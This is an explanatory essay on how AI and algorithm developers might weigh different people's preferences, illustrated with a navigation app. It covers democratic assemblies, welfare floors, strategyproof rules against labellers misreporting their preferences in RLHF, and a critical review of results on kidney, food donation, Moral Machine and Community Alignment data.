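Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, think the weights of different groups may need to change between stages of a system's development. They propose deciding such questions democratically, for instance through a deliberative council with expert advisers, so that developers can't use technical arguments to override what the public wants. For the navigation app, drivers might have more influence over how it displays directions, and residents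 more influence over which streets it may use.

An assembly of residents and drivers could have anything from a purely advisory role to full control. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, distinguish six levels, which would work as follows for a floor on Ann's welfare:

| Level | How the company and the public set the floor |
|---|---|
| 0 | The company decides alone |
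| 1 | An assembly gives advice, which the company interprets |
| 2 | An assembly sets the floor, and the company can change or veto it only by a procedure fixed in advance |
| 3 | The assembly's decision binds the company |
| 4 | An assembly meets automatically under agreed conditions, such as before each new version of the app |
| 5 | Democratic bodies also decide when and how assemblies meet |

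Ovadya and colleagues don't recommend the highest level everywhere. If an assembly is poorly informed or unrepresentative, making its decision binding commits the company to a mistake. They describe an experiment by the AI company Anthropic, in which a roughly representative group of Americans proposed and rated principles for a model. Anthropic trained a research model on the results and later used one of the principles for a model it released, so the public influenced the company's decision but did not control it.

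Limits on harm seem better suited to an assembly than weights. Most people would struggle to say whether Ann should have a weight of 0.3 or 0.4, but they can discuss how many cars a street's residents should have to put up with at night. A town could set such limits through a public process and leave the company to find the best routes within them. Whoever runs the assembly would have to invite people like Dee, who may not know that the app is causing the traffic outside their homes.

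The assembly would also need to see who would lose from each floor, and how much. If its members learned that giving each driver a gain of 0.1 takes 0.3 from Ann, they might choose a lower floor or ask why the company was comparing everyone's outcome with a coin toss.

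## Keeping people from gaining by misreporting their preferences

Even with well-chosen weights, the company relies on people to report their preferences honestly. If Ann, Ben and Cam have equal weights and report honestly, the utilitarian optimum keeps cars off the shortcut and Ben's welfare is −0.25. But Ben could report (5, 1) instead of his true preference vector, (2, 1). The reported values for the shortcut would then add up to −6 + 5 + 2 = 1, so the app would always take it. Ben's true welfare would rise to 0.75, and Ann's would fall from 1.75 to −1.25. Ben could get the same result by reporting any value above 4 for the shortcut.

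Adding up utilities gives more influence to people with more at stake, so people have a reason to overstate their stakes. If Ben reports 5, Ann can report −60, and Ben can then report 100. A cap on reports would stop the escalation, but people would still exaggerate. With a cap of 10, Ann would report −10 and each driver would report 10, so the sum would give the same result as a majority vote.

Normalising the vectors doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose only Ann and Ben have standing, and the company divides each person's vector by their best case. Their honest values for the shortcut are then −3.4 and 2.7, so Ann wins. If Ben pretends not to care about the bridges and reports (2, 0), his value rises to 4 and he wins. Ann can do the same, but then they tie, and the company has no evidence that they both prefer the east bridge.

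If the company estimates preferences from choices, Ben can misreport his without stating a false number. An honest Ben would pick the main road in two or three of every twenty questions about the shortcut, while someone with a true value of 5 would almost never pick the main road. Ben can imitate that person by always picking the shortcut, and the company could not tell whether he was lying or just paying attention.

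Wojtowicz and colleagues don't think misreporting is a major problem for today's chatbots, but they expect it to matter more as algorithms make more consequential decisions. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that the people who label training data become strategic once they understand how a developer combines their answers. How much this matters probably depends on who the labellers are. A paid labeller in another country has little to gain from misreporting a preference about Ann's street, but Ann and Ben have a lot.

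Welfare floors limit how much one person's misreport can hurt others. Suppose everyone's floor is 0. If Ben reports (5, 1), the app takes the shortcut 58% of the time instead of 25%, and Ann's welfare falls from 1 to 0. It can't fall further because her floor depends on her own report. But floors also create a new reason to lie. If Ben reports (2, 0), he appears to get nothing from the bridge, so the app has to take the shortcut half the time to keep him at his floor. His true welfare is then 0.25 instead of 0.

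### Menus that a person's own report cannot change

A rule is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences, whatever the others report. A rule that ignores all reports and tosses a coin for every decision is strategyproof but useless. Wojtowicz and colleagues therefore also require unanimity, which means that if everyone has the same preferences, the rule must choose the impact that is best for them.

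They describe all strategyproof rules by adapting a result that Salvador Barberà and Bezalel Peleg published in 1990. Ben's menu is the list of all the impacts he could bring about by changing his own report while everyone else's reports stay fixed. A rule is strategyproof exactly when it always gives each person their favourite impact from their menu. Ben's report can't change his menu, so the best he can do is report truthfully which impact he prefers.

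The utilitarian rule fails this test. If Ann and Cam report honestly, Ben can bring about any of the four corners of the impact space by reporting large enough numbers. His favourite is the corner with the shortcut and the east bridge, but an honest report gets him the corner without the shortcut.

A majority vote on each kind of query passes this test. Ann and Cam disagree about the shortcut but agree about the bridge, so Ben's menu has two items, the east bridge with or without the shortcut. An honest vote gets him the one he prefers. Ann's menu has only one item, because Ben and Cam agree about both the shortcut and the bridge. Her vote can't change the outcome, so she has no reason to lie.

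The menu result shows how to test a rule, but it doesn't list the rules that pass. Economists have no explicit description of all strategyproof rules, even for lotteries over a few options. Wojtowicz and colleagues therefore study two families of rules that they can describe completely.

### Voting on each query

In a method called voting by issues, the company uses each person's report only to determine which option that person prefers on each query. It then applies a voting rule to each query separately. The rule can be a simple majority, a two-thirds majority or a lottery, and it can differ between queries. Whichever rule it uses, an extra vote for an option must never make that option less likely, and an option that everyone prefers must always win.

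Every rule of this kind is strategyproof. Ben's welfare is a sum over queries, and his vote on one query has no effect on the others. On each query, voting for the option he prefers never hurts him. An honest preference vector casts that vote on every query, so no other report can do better. Reporting 5 instead of 2 for the shortcut changes nothing, because both numbers count as one vote in favour.

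The argument depends on utility being a sum. If Ben could tolerate losing either the shortcut or the east bridge, but not both, his best vote on one would depend on whether he lost the other.

### Deciding by lottery

A random dictatorship picks one person by lottery and follows that person's reported preferences. It is strategyproof because a person's report matters only if they are picked, and an honest report then gets them what they want. Misreporting can't improve their chance of being picked. The rule is also a form of voting by issues in which an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes.

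With equal chances, Ann's favourite impact is (−1/4, 1/4), and Ben and Cam both favour (1/4, 1/4). The average of the three is (1/12, 1/4), so the app takes the shortcut two thirds of the time and always uses the east bridge.

| Rule | Shortcut taken | Ann | Ben and Cam, each | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian, honest reports | 0% | 1.75 | −0.25 | 0.417 |
| Utilitarian, Ben reports (5, 1) | 100% | −1.25 | 0.75 | 0.083 |
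| Majority vote on each query | 100% | −1.25 | 0.75 | 0.083 |
| Random dictatorship, equal chances | 67% | −0.25 | 0.42 | 0.194 |

The company could hold one draw for the lifetime of the app or a new draw for each query. Both give the same expected impact, so they are equally good under the framework. Ann might still prefer a new draw for each query, because a single draw would give her a two-thirds chance of having every shortcut trip go past her house for years.

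The company can use one model instead of drawing at random from a separate model for each person, provided the average of people's favourite impacts lies in the interior of the impact space. A single model setting then produces that average, and the model's ordinary randomness has the same effect on everyone's welfare as the lottery. For example, if Cam preferred the west bridge, the app would need to take the shortcut two thirds of the time and the east bridge two thirds of the time, and the setting (0.69, 0.69) does this.

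In the original example, everyone wants the east bridge, so the target is on the edge of the space and the company can only approach it. The setting (0.69, 5) uses the east bridge 99.3% of the time and gives Ann −0.253 instead of −0.25.

A figure caption in the paper by Wojtowicz and colleagues describes the line between two people's favourite impacts as the set of everything strategyproof rules can achieve. The caption is too strong because it leaves out other forms of voting by issues, which Wojtowicz and colleagues prove are strategyproof in the same paper. Allan Gibbard's 1977 result does leave only random dictatorships, but it applies when people may have any preferences over the outcomes. The framework allows only preferences that are sums over features, which leaves room for other rules.

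These other rules can produce a higher sum than any lottery, as the case of Dee, who lives beside the east bridge, shows. If Ann alone decides about the shortcut and Dee alone decides about the bridge, the rule is voting by issues, so it is strategyproof. It also produces the utilitarian optimum for all four people, with a sum of 1.75. An equal lottery would give −0.75 if Dee, who doesn't care about the shortcut, tossed a coin for it. The best lottery, in which Dee always wins, would give 1.25. But to use voting by issues this way, the company has to know in advance that Ann and Dee are the right people to decide.

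Wojtowicz and colleagues list as a limitation that their strategyproofness results rely on announcing everyone's chances in advance. The announcement would let Ben know that his report can't change his chance of winning the draw. As long as it can't, he does best by reporting his preferences honestly, whether that chance is 1% or 90%.

### The cost of ignoring strength of preference

These rules prevent exaggeration by ignoring how strongly people feel. A small group with a lot at stake can therefore lose to a majority that hardly cares. In the example, the equal lottery achieves less than half of the optimal average welfare. If the shortcut were worth −13 to Ann instead of −6, the lottery's average welfare would be zero, while the optimal average would be 1. If the shortcut were even worse for her, a coin toss would give people higher average welfare than the lottery.

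The company could fix this example by giving Ann a better chance in the draw. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that no fixed set of chances is safe for every population, unless all the welfare weight belongs to one person. Their proof constructs a population in which strong preferences cancel out and leave a weak preference that everyone shares. For example, suppose another town has three residents with equal welfare weights:

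| | Shortcut | East bridge |
|---|---|---|
| First resident | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Second and third residents, each | −0.4 | −0.6 |
| Average | 0.1 | −0.1 |

Each resident values the shortcut 0.2 more than the east bridge. The best impact for the group is to take the shortcut and avoid the east bridge, for an average welfare of 0.05. But the first resident would most like to have both, and the others would most like to have neither. Any lottery between these favourites changes both entries of the impact vector by the same amount, so the average welfare is always zero. The general proof works the same way for any symmetrical convex impact space with at least two dimensions, by making the shared preference so weak that it hardly affects anyone's favourite.

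The loss is smaller when people's preferences are similar. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that

loss in average welfare ≤ *D* × Σ λₙ‖θₙ − θ̄‖

Here *D* is the greatest distance between two points in the impact space, λₙ is person *n*'s chance in the lottery, and ‖θₙ − θ̄‖ is the distance between that person's preference vector and the average. The reasoning is that a person's favourite impact is at least as good for them as the utilitarian optimum, so it can be worse for the group only to the extent that their preferences differ from the average.

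If everyone has the same preferences, the limit is zero. In Ann's town the limit is about 2.5 and the actual loss is 0.22, so the limit isn't very informative for a population this divided. It also applies to the size of the loss, not to its share of the optimum. In the second town, the lottery loses the entire possible gain, but that gain is only 0.05.

### Exaggeration in RLHF

Under RLHF, labellers gain by exaggerating their preferences as long as their choices are not perfectly consistent. When each person's share of the labels is the same for every kind of query, Ben's labels affect only his own part of the model's average impact. The more consistently he picks the options he prefers, the better that part is for him. According to Wojtowicz and colleagues, he therefore has no best report, because he could always do better by exaggerating slightly more.

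With honest labels, Ben's welfare is 0.20 and Ann's is −0.15. If he always picks the shortcut and the east bridge, the app takes the shortcut 63% of the time instead of 59%. His welfare rises to 0.29 and Ann's falls to −0.22. He gains less than he did by lying under the utilitarian rule, because his share of the labels on any question can't exceed 100%.

If all three always pick the option they prefer, nobody can gain any more by exaggerating. The model then has the same impact as the equal lottery, which is strategyproof. When everyone exaggerates, average welfare rises from 0.086 to 0.194, because the app always uses the bridge that everyone wants, but Ann, who has the most at stake, does worse.

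RLHF approaches voting by issues as labellers become more consistent. The difference between the two shrinks exponentially as labellers' precision increases, but more slowly for people who are nearly indifferent on some query. If Ann, Ben and Cam chose with five times their current precision, the model's impact would be within 0.007 of the lottery's.

Real labellers are far less consistent than this. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports experiments on two datasets of human ratings, in which people's inconsistencies leaned systematically in particular directions. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's judgement about harm on 18.6% of prompts. The paper argues that some answers express no real preference, in which case it is unclear what an honest report would be. Removing inconsistent raters could also encourage strategic behaviour, because someone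 who always gives the same answer to get their way would pass the filter.

### Using the median

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study what happens when labellers misreport their preferences to change the trained model. They prove that two existing methods for learning from people with different preferences are not strategyproof. With one of these methods, a single strategic labeller can reduce average welfare from nearly the maximum to almost nothing. In their example, this labeller disagrees strongly with all the others and gains influence by pretending to care about a feature that matters to nobody.

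They also prove that a strategyproof method can't guarantee more than 1/*k* of the optimal welfare, where *k* is the number of labellers. With 100 labellers, the guarantee is at most 1%. The proof uses a form of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, under which a strategyproof voting rule must either always follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options. Following one voter yields little welfare when everyone else wants the opposite, and the two fixed options may both be worthless.

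Voting by issues avoids this choice because each query in the framework of Wojtowicz and colleagues has only two options, and a majority vote between two options is strategyproof. But voting by issues can produce poor average welfare, as in Ann's case.

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose an approximately strategyproof method. It estimates each labeller's preference vector, with a margin of error, and takes the median value for each feature. It then chooses the model that does best under the least favourable preferences within that margin. Using the median removes most of the incentive to exaggerate. For example, the values for the shortcut are −6, 2 and 2, so the median is 2, and it stays at 2 if Ben reports 5 or Ann reports −60.

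The method assumes that the model can vary each feature independently, so the possible outcomes form a rectangle or its equivalent in more dimensions. The square in the two-issue example meets this condition, but the earlier hexagon does not, because some trips link the shortcut to the east bridge. With the hexagon, Ben might misreport his view of the bridge to get the shortcut.

A labeller may still gain a little by lying, because the company has to estimate preferences from a limited number of comparisons. The possible gain is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of comparisons per person, as long as the comparisons cover the model's possible behaviour well enough.

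Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that, under their assumptions, the model approaches the optimum as the numbers of labellers and comparisons grow. This can't hold for every population. In a large town where one resident in three is like Ann and the rest are like Ben, the median value for the shortcut would stay at 2 however many people took part, so the app would keep sending cars past the houses of people like Ann even though the average value would be −2/3.

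### Charging people for their influence

Payments can encourage honesty without ignoring strength of preference. In a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) scheme, people pay for the loss their report causes others. Suppose the company could express welfare in money. If Ben reports (5, 1), the combined welfare of Ann and Cam falls from 1.5 to −0.5, so he pays 2. He gains only 1 from the shortcut, so lying leaves him worse off. If he is honest, his report doesn't change the outcome and he pays nothing.

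Ann also has to pay 2, because her honest report leaves each driver worse off by 1. Quiet is worth 3 more to her than having cars on her street, so she would pay. But many people would object to charging a resident for keeping traffic away from her own home, and a poor resident might not be able to afford the payment. Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid payments because they are often impractical.

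*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes payment schemes for a different problem, getting honest opinions when nobody can check the answers. One, the Bayesian truth serum, pays more for answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. This could encourage a paid labeller to answer carefully. It would do less to stop Ben from lying, since a daily shortcut may be worth more to him than the payment.

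### Checking stakes from outside

The company could also measure stakes instead of asking about them. It could count the cars that pass each house at night and use trip records to calculate how many minutes each driver would save. Voting by issues allows different weights on different queries, and it remains strategyproof as long as people's reports don't affect the weights. If the measurements justified giving Ann three votes on the shortcut and each driver one, the app would always stay on the main road, which is the utilitarian optimum.

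People could still try to change the measurements. Ben could make extra trips to look like a heavier user, but this would take time and fuel, while a false report would take neither. The company could also base the weights on records from before it announced the rule. Those records would go out of date as people moved house or changed jobs, so the company would have to update them, and people could then change their behaviour to influence the next update.

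A more serious limitation is that measurements don't show how much an effect matters to a particular person. What people spend to avoid an effect, for example on double glazing, is some evidence, but it also depends on their wealth. Somebody would still have to decide how much voting weight a noisy night should get relative to a saved minute. An assembly could set these weights for everyone on a street, so that individual residents would gain little by exaggerating their own stakes.

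When a chatbot answers questions about religion, there is often nothing comparable to measure. The company would then have to either trust people's reports of how much they care or use a rule that ignores those reports.

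## What the method showed on real preference data

Wojtowicz and colleagues tried their framework on real people's choices about kidneys, donated food, car accidents and chatbot answers. For each dataset, they estimated every participant's preference vector from that person's choices. They treated the questions in the dataset as the queries an algorithm would face in use, then calculated how each participant would fare under different rules. Nobody deployed these algorithms, so the results hold only if the estimates are right.

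### Who answered and who would bear the outcome

| Dataset | Who answered | Who would bear the outcome | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | Participants in online research | Patients who need a kidney | None intended |
| Food donation | 19 people from different parts of a food charity | Volunteers who drive, recipient organisations, and the people who eat the food | Partial |
| Moral Machine | Visitors to a website | People in or near a self-driving car | Hypothetical |
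| Community Alignment | 2,387 paid annotators | People who use a chatbot | Fairly close |

The kidney data come from *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), in which people on the research platform Prolific chose which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. In one case, the first patient would gain 25 years of life, had two elderly dependents and had waited five years. The second would gain 20 years, had one elderly dependent and had waited seven. The patients also differed in weight and in how many hours a week they could work after the transplant. Participants chose the first patient 63% of the time.

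The participants had nothing to gain or lose from these decisions. Their "welfare" in the calculation measures how well an algorithm's choices agree with their judgements about strangers, and a negative figure means coin tosses would have agreed with them better. The patients are the ones with something at stake, but the calculation contains no preference vector for any of them. If a hospital set a welfare floor for each participant, it might give a kidney to a different patient just to reduce one participant's disagreement with the algorithm.

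Research of this kind uses "preferences" in an unusual sense. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, note that decision theory defines preferences over outcomes, whereas they apply the word to judgements about actions. A hospital may still have good reasons to consult the public about such judgements, but equal votes would suit that purpose better than adding up utilities, because someone who feels strongly about obesity does not have more at stake than someone who feels mildly about it.

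The same problem affects the Moral Machine data, from an experiment that Awad and colleagues published in 2018. Millions of people chose which of two groups a self-driving car should spare, with characters that included children, doctors, criminals and dogs. A participant might one day be a pedestrian in front of such a car, but the answers record what that person thinks the car should do, not how the accident would affect them.

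The food data, which come from the WeBuildAI project, mix personal interests with judgments about other people's welfare. A volunteer who prefers short drives is partly describing the burden on themselves, while a donor who favours poor neighbourhoods is judging what would be good for others. The model adds both into one utility.

### Chatbot answers chosen to be different

The Community Alignment dataset comes closest to asking the people affected. Zhang, Milli and colleagues hired 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India to build it (*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, 2025). Each annotator repeatedly chose the best of four answers to a prompt. The researchers supplied some of the opening prompts, and the annotators wrote the others and all the follow-up messages. The median annotator held 26 conversations and made 67 choices. Annotators who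 wrote their own questions and read the answers were in much the same position as ordinary users.

The answers in the dataset were designed to be more varied than those models usually give. In a separate survey of 15,000 people, Zhang and colleagues had found that 21 language models gave very similar answers in English, which matched only 41% of people's preference scores on two broad dimensions of values. When a model generated four answers independently, the set included one with traditional values only 15% of the time, on average. People who wanted such an answer could rarely choose one, so their choices revealed little about what they wanted. Asking a model to write four answers "that represent diverse values" raised the figure to 60%. Zhang and colleagues used this method for the dataset and added one default answer to each opening set.

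This makes the dataset better for learning what people want but less representative of what a chatbot does in use. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would prefer a reply that affirms their faith, and others a secular one. If the dataset contains both replies and the model favours the secular one, a religious user's measured welfare falls. But if a chatbot's possible replies are all secular, this user never gets the reply they want, yet the calculation would show almost no harm, because a coin toss between two secular replies would serve them just as badly.

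Wojtowicz and colleagues kept the 2,387 annotators who had given at least 20 responses. Zhang and colleagues had balanced part of their dataset by age, gender and ethnicity, but a group selected by number of responses may not have that balance. The calculation also ignores differences in who sees which answers. It counts an annotator in Brazil as gaining or losing from answers to questions that someone in France wrote, though a real user would usually read only the answers to their own questions.

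### Annotators who do worse than under a coin toss

On Community Alignment, some annotators had negative welfare under the utilitarian optimum, RLHF and the random dictatorship.

When Wojtowicz and colleagues added welfare floors, nobody fell below the chosen minimum. Average welfare fell, and it fell further as they raised the floor towards zero. Most of this loss came from protecting a few annotators whose floors were binding, meaning they would otherwise have fallen below the minimum. Leaving one of these annotators out of the data let the model move back towards the utilitarian optimum, which helped everyone else. The pattern was similar when the floor let each annotator lose up to 5% of their own best case.

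The theory already implied that only binding floors lower other people's welfare, and the data showed that only a few floors bind. However, a rule that must satisfy thousands of floors depends heavily on the most unusual preference vectors, and some of these may be unusual only because they are poorly estimated. An annotator who gave 20 responses, from which the researchers estimated 15 numbers, could look like a lone dissenter by chance. The floor would then lower everyone else's welfare to protect a preference that nobody has.

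These results also assume that people choose very consistently. Wojtowicz and colleagues multiplied the fitted preferences by 100, which makes choices almost certain. At lower precision, the gap between the best-off and worst-off annotators was smaller. A company should therefore calculate harms at the precision its own model will have in use.

### How much the random dictatorship loses

The table gives the random dictatorship's loss as a share of the utilitarian optimum's improvement over a coin toss. The majority margin is the difference between the shares of people who favour each option, averaged over all queries. A margin of 0.66 corresponds to an 83% to 17% split. The last column, calculated for comparison, assumes that every query has the average margin and that everyone feels equally strongly.

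| Dataset | Reported loss | Average majority margin | Loss with equal margins and equal strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 15.7% | 0.66 | 34% |
| Community Alignment | 26.0% | 0.60 | 40% |
| Food donation | 31.0% | 0.52 | 48% |
| Moral Machine | 41.8% | 0.41 | 59% |

If every query had a margin of *M*, the lottery would follow the majority with probability (1 + *M*)/2 and achieve a share *M* of the possible improvement, losing the remaining 1 − *M*. The reported losses are smaller, probably in part because margins vary. Suppose people agree completely on half the queries and split evenly on the rest. The average margin is 0.5, but the lottery loses nothing, because an even split between equally strong preferences leaves nothing to gain.

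In the first version of the paper, from August 2026, Wojtowicz and colleagues wrote that the random dictatorship "loses a fraction" of the optimal welfare in these datasets. They changed this to "only a limited fraction" in the revised version. The new wording is fair compared with the worst case, in which the lottery loses almost everything. But a loss of 41.8% is large by most other standards, and not far from the 53% that the equal lottery lost in the street example.

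Wojtowicz and colleagues attribute the limited losses to how people disagree. In the kidney and food data, people mostly agree on whether each feature is good or bad and differ on how much it matters. In the other two datasets, they often also disagree on whether a feature is good or bad. This explanation does not fit the order of the results, because the lottery loses more on the food data than on Community Alignment.

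People who like the same features can still make opposite choices. Suppose one person values a shorter drive at 3 and a poorer neighbourhood at 1, and another values them at 1 and 3. Between a nearby recipient in a richer area and a distant one in a poorer area, the first person prefers the nearby recipient by 2 and the second the distant one by 2. The majority margin measures this kind of disagreement directly, and in these four datasets the loss falls as the margin rises.

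The table shows how much welfare is lost under one strategyproof rule, the lottery, and another such rule might lose less. Wojtowicz and colleagues did not test a majority vote on each query, which is also strategyproof and would lose no welfare if everyone felt equally strongly. But the lottery has the advantage of sometimes giving minorities what they want. At high precision, welfare varied less between people under the lottery than under RLHF or the utilitarian optimum.

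### How well the estimates predict choices

Every result so far depends on the estimated preference vectors. To test them, Wojtowicz and colleagues divided each person's choices into five parts, fitted the model to four and predicted the fifth. They repeated this until they had predicted every part.

| Dataset | Comparisons per person | Features | Correct predictions | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
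| Kidney allocation | 480 | 5 | 87.8% | 0.285 |
| Food donation | 45 | 7 | 79.5% | 0.447 |
| Community Alignment | 57 | 15 | 74.5% | 0.512 |
| Moral Machine | 69 | 20 | 60.1% | 1.005 |

Log loss measures how much probability the model gave to the choices people made, and lower is better. A model that always predicted 50% would score 0.693. The Moral Machine model scores worse than that, though it predicts 60.1% of choices correctly, because it often assigns very high probability to the wrong choice. Such overconfidence is a serious fault in a framework that adds up strengths of preference. Errors this large can also make people seem to disagree more than they do, so part of the 41.8% loss may come from poor estimates.

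The amount of data explains much of the difference between datasets. The kidney researchers had about 96 comparisons for each number they needed to estimate, while the Moral Machine and Community Alignment datasets have only three or four.

Participants changed 6.9% of their answers to repeated questions, so the kidney model's highest possible accuracy on those questions is 93.1%. The linear model reached 89.9%.

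That limit is an average over easy and difficult cases. Boerstler and colleagues designed half of the repeated cases to be easy, and participants gave their usual answer to those at least 99% of the time. On the three controversial cases, they gave a different answer 12% to 14% of the time. A single survey is least reliable in cases like these, where people disagree and an allocation rule matters most.

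Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each of a participant's 60-question sessions. Two linear models of the same person agreed on 82.7% of all possible comparisons on average, only slightly more than the 77.7% for models of two different people. When the researchers generated answers from a fixed rule, models of different sessions still agreed on only 89.3%. Some of the instability therefore comes from fitting a model to so few answers, and some from people's changing judgements. Models fitted to individuals in Community Alignment may be similarly unstable, because the average person there provided about as many comparisons as one kidney session.

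### What the linearity check can rule out

To test the assumption that utility is a weighted sum of features, Wojtowicz and colleagues added the square of each feature. They then calculated how much welfare an algorithm would lose if it assumed the simpler utilities when the more flexible ones were correct.

| Dataset | Welfare lost by assuming linearity | Correlation between the two estimates of individual welfare |
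|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 1.1% | 0.94 |
| Food donation | 0.9% | 0.95 |
| Community Alignment | 4.0% | 0.79 |
| Moral Machine | 1.7% | 0.91 |

The kidney result is the most convincing because squared terms improved predictions for 56 of the 77 people tested, yet people still lost little under the simpler model without them. For Moral Machine, squared terms helped only one person in 200 and doubled the log loss to about 2. The 1.7% figure therefore comes from comparing a poor model with a worse one, and is weak evidence of how much people would really lose.

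A small total loss can also hide larger changes for individuals. On Community Alignment, the correlation of 0.79 means that adding the squares noticeably changed some people's estimated welfare. The check also can't detect whether participants cared about a feature that the researchers left out of both models, such as whether a patient had young children.

### Whether the data can identify who imposes costs on whom

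Participation externalities are harder to estimate than average welfare because they depend on small changes in the model when one person joins or leaves. To check their estimates, Wojtowicz and colleagues randomly split each person's choices in half, calculated the externalities from each half, and measured the correlation between the results, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship.

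| Dataset | Correlation between halves |
|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 0.90 |
| Food donation | 0.46 |
| Community Alignment | 0.39 |
| Moral Machine | 0.08 |

Estimates from all of a person's answers should be more reliable than estimates from half of them. Correcting for this with the standard Spearman–Brown formula would raise the reliability to about 0.56 for Community Alignment and about 0.15 for Moral Machine, which is still too low to single out individuals in either dataset.

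The kidney data can support claims about which participants' judgements move the algorithm away from what others think, but not about who would live longer. The Community Alignment data make it reasonable to conclude that one model would serve some annotators badly, and that floors would help them but leave others worse off. Naming the few people responsible for those losses would be unsafe, because the list comes from the same uncertain estimates. The Moral Machine results illustrate how the calculation works but cannot support claims about particular people. The food results come from 19 people at one charity, and a different group might disagree among themselves in different ways.

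### Questions to ask before relying on such an analysis

If the navigation company published a similar analysis for Ann's town and reported that its app leaves 95% of people better off, a resident should first ask who those people are. A survey of drivers would leave out Ann. A survey asking the general public how cars should be routed would measure approval, and the company would still need to find out how the traffic affects the people on her street.

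A reader can next check which routes the company compared and whether they match the choices the app makes every day. The company should compare its results with traffic before the app was introduced, as well as with choosing between routes at random.

The company should then show that its estimates predict choices it left out when making them. It should report log loss as well as accuracy, and compare both with a coin toss and with how often people repeat their own answers. If it claims that particular residents gain or lose, it should repeat the calculation on separate halves of the data and publish how many of those people switch between gaining and losing. It should run the same check on anyone whose floor is binding before telling other residents that protecting that person makes their journeys longer.

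Ann's main question is how much the worst-off 5% lose, which an average doesn't show. The company should publish the loss for that 5% and say whether those people live on the same few streets. It should also recalculate the loss with different weights, floors and levels of precision.

Wojtowicz and colleagues have published their code, and the kidney, Moral Machine and Community Alignment data are public, so other researchers can rerun those three analyses with different assumptions. The food data are private, so they would need permission from the WeBuildAI researchers to check those results.
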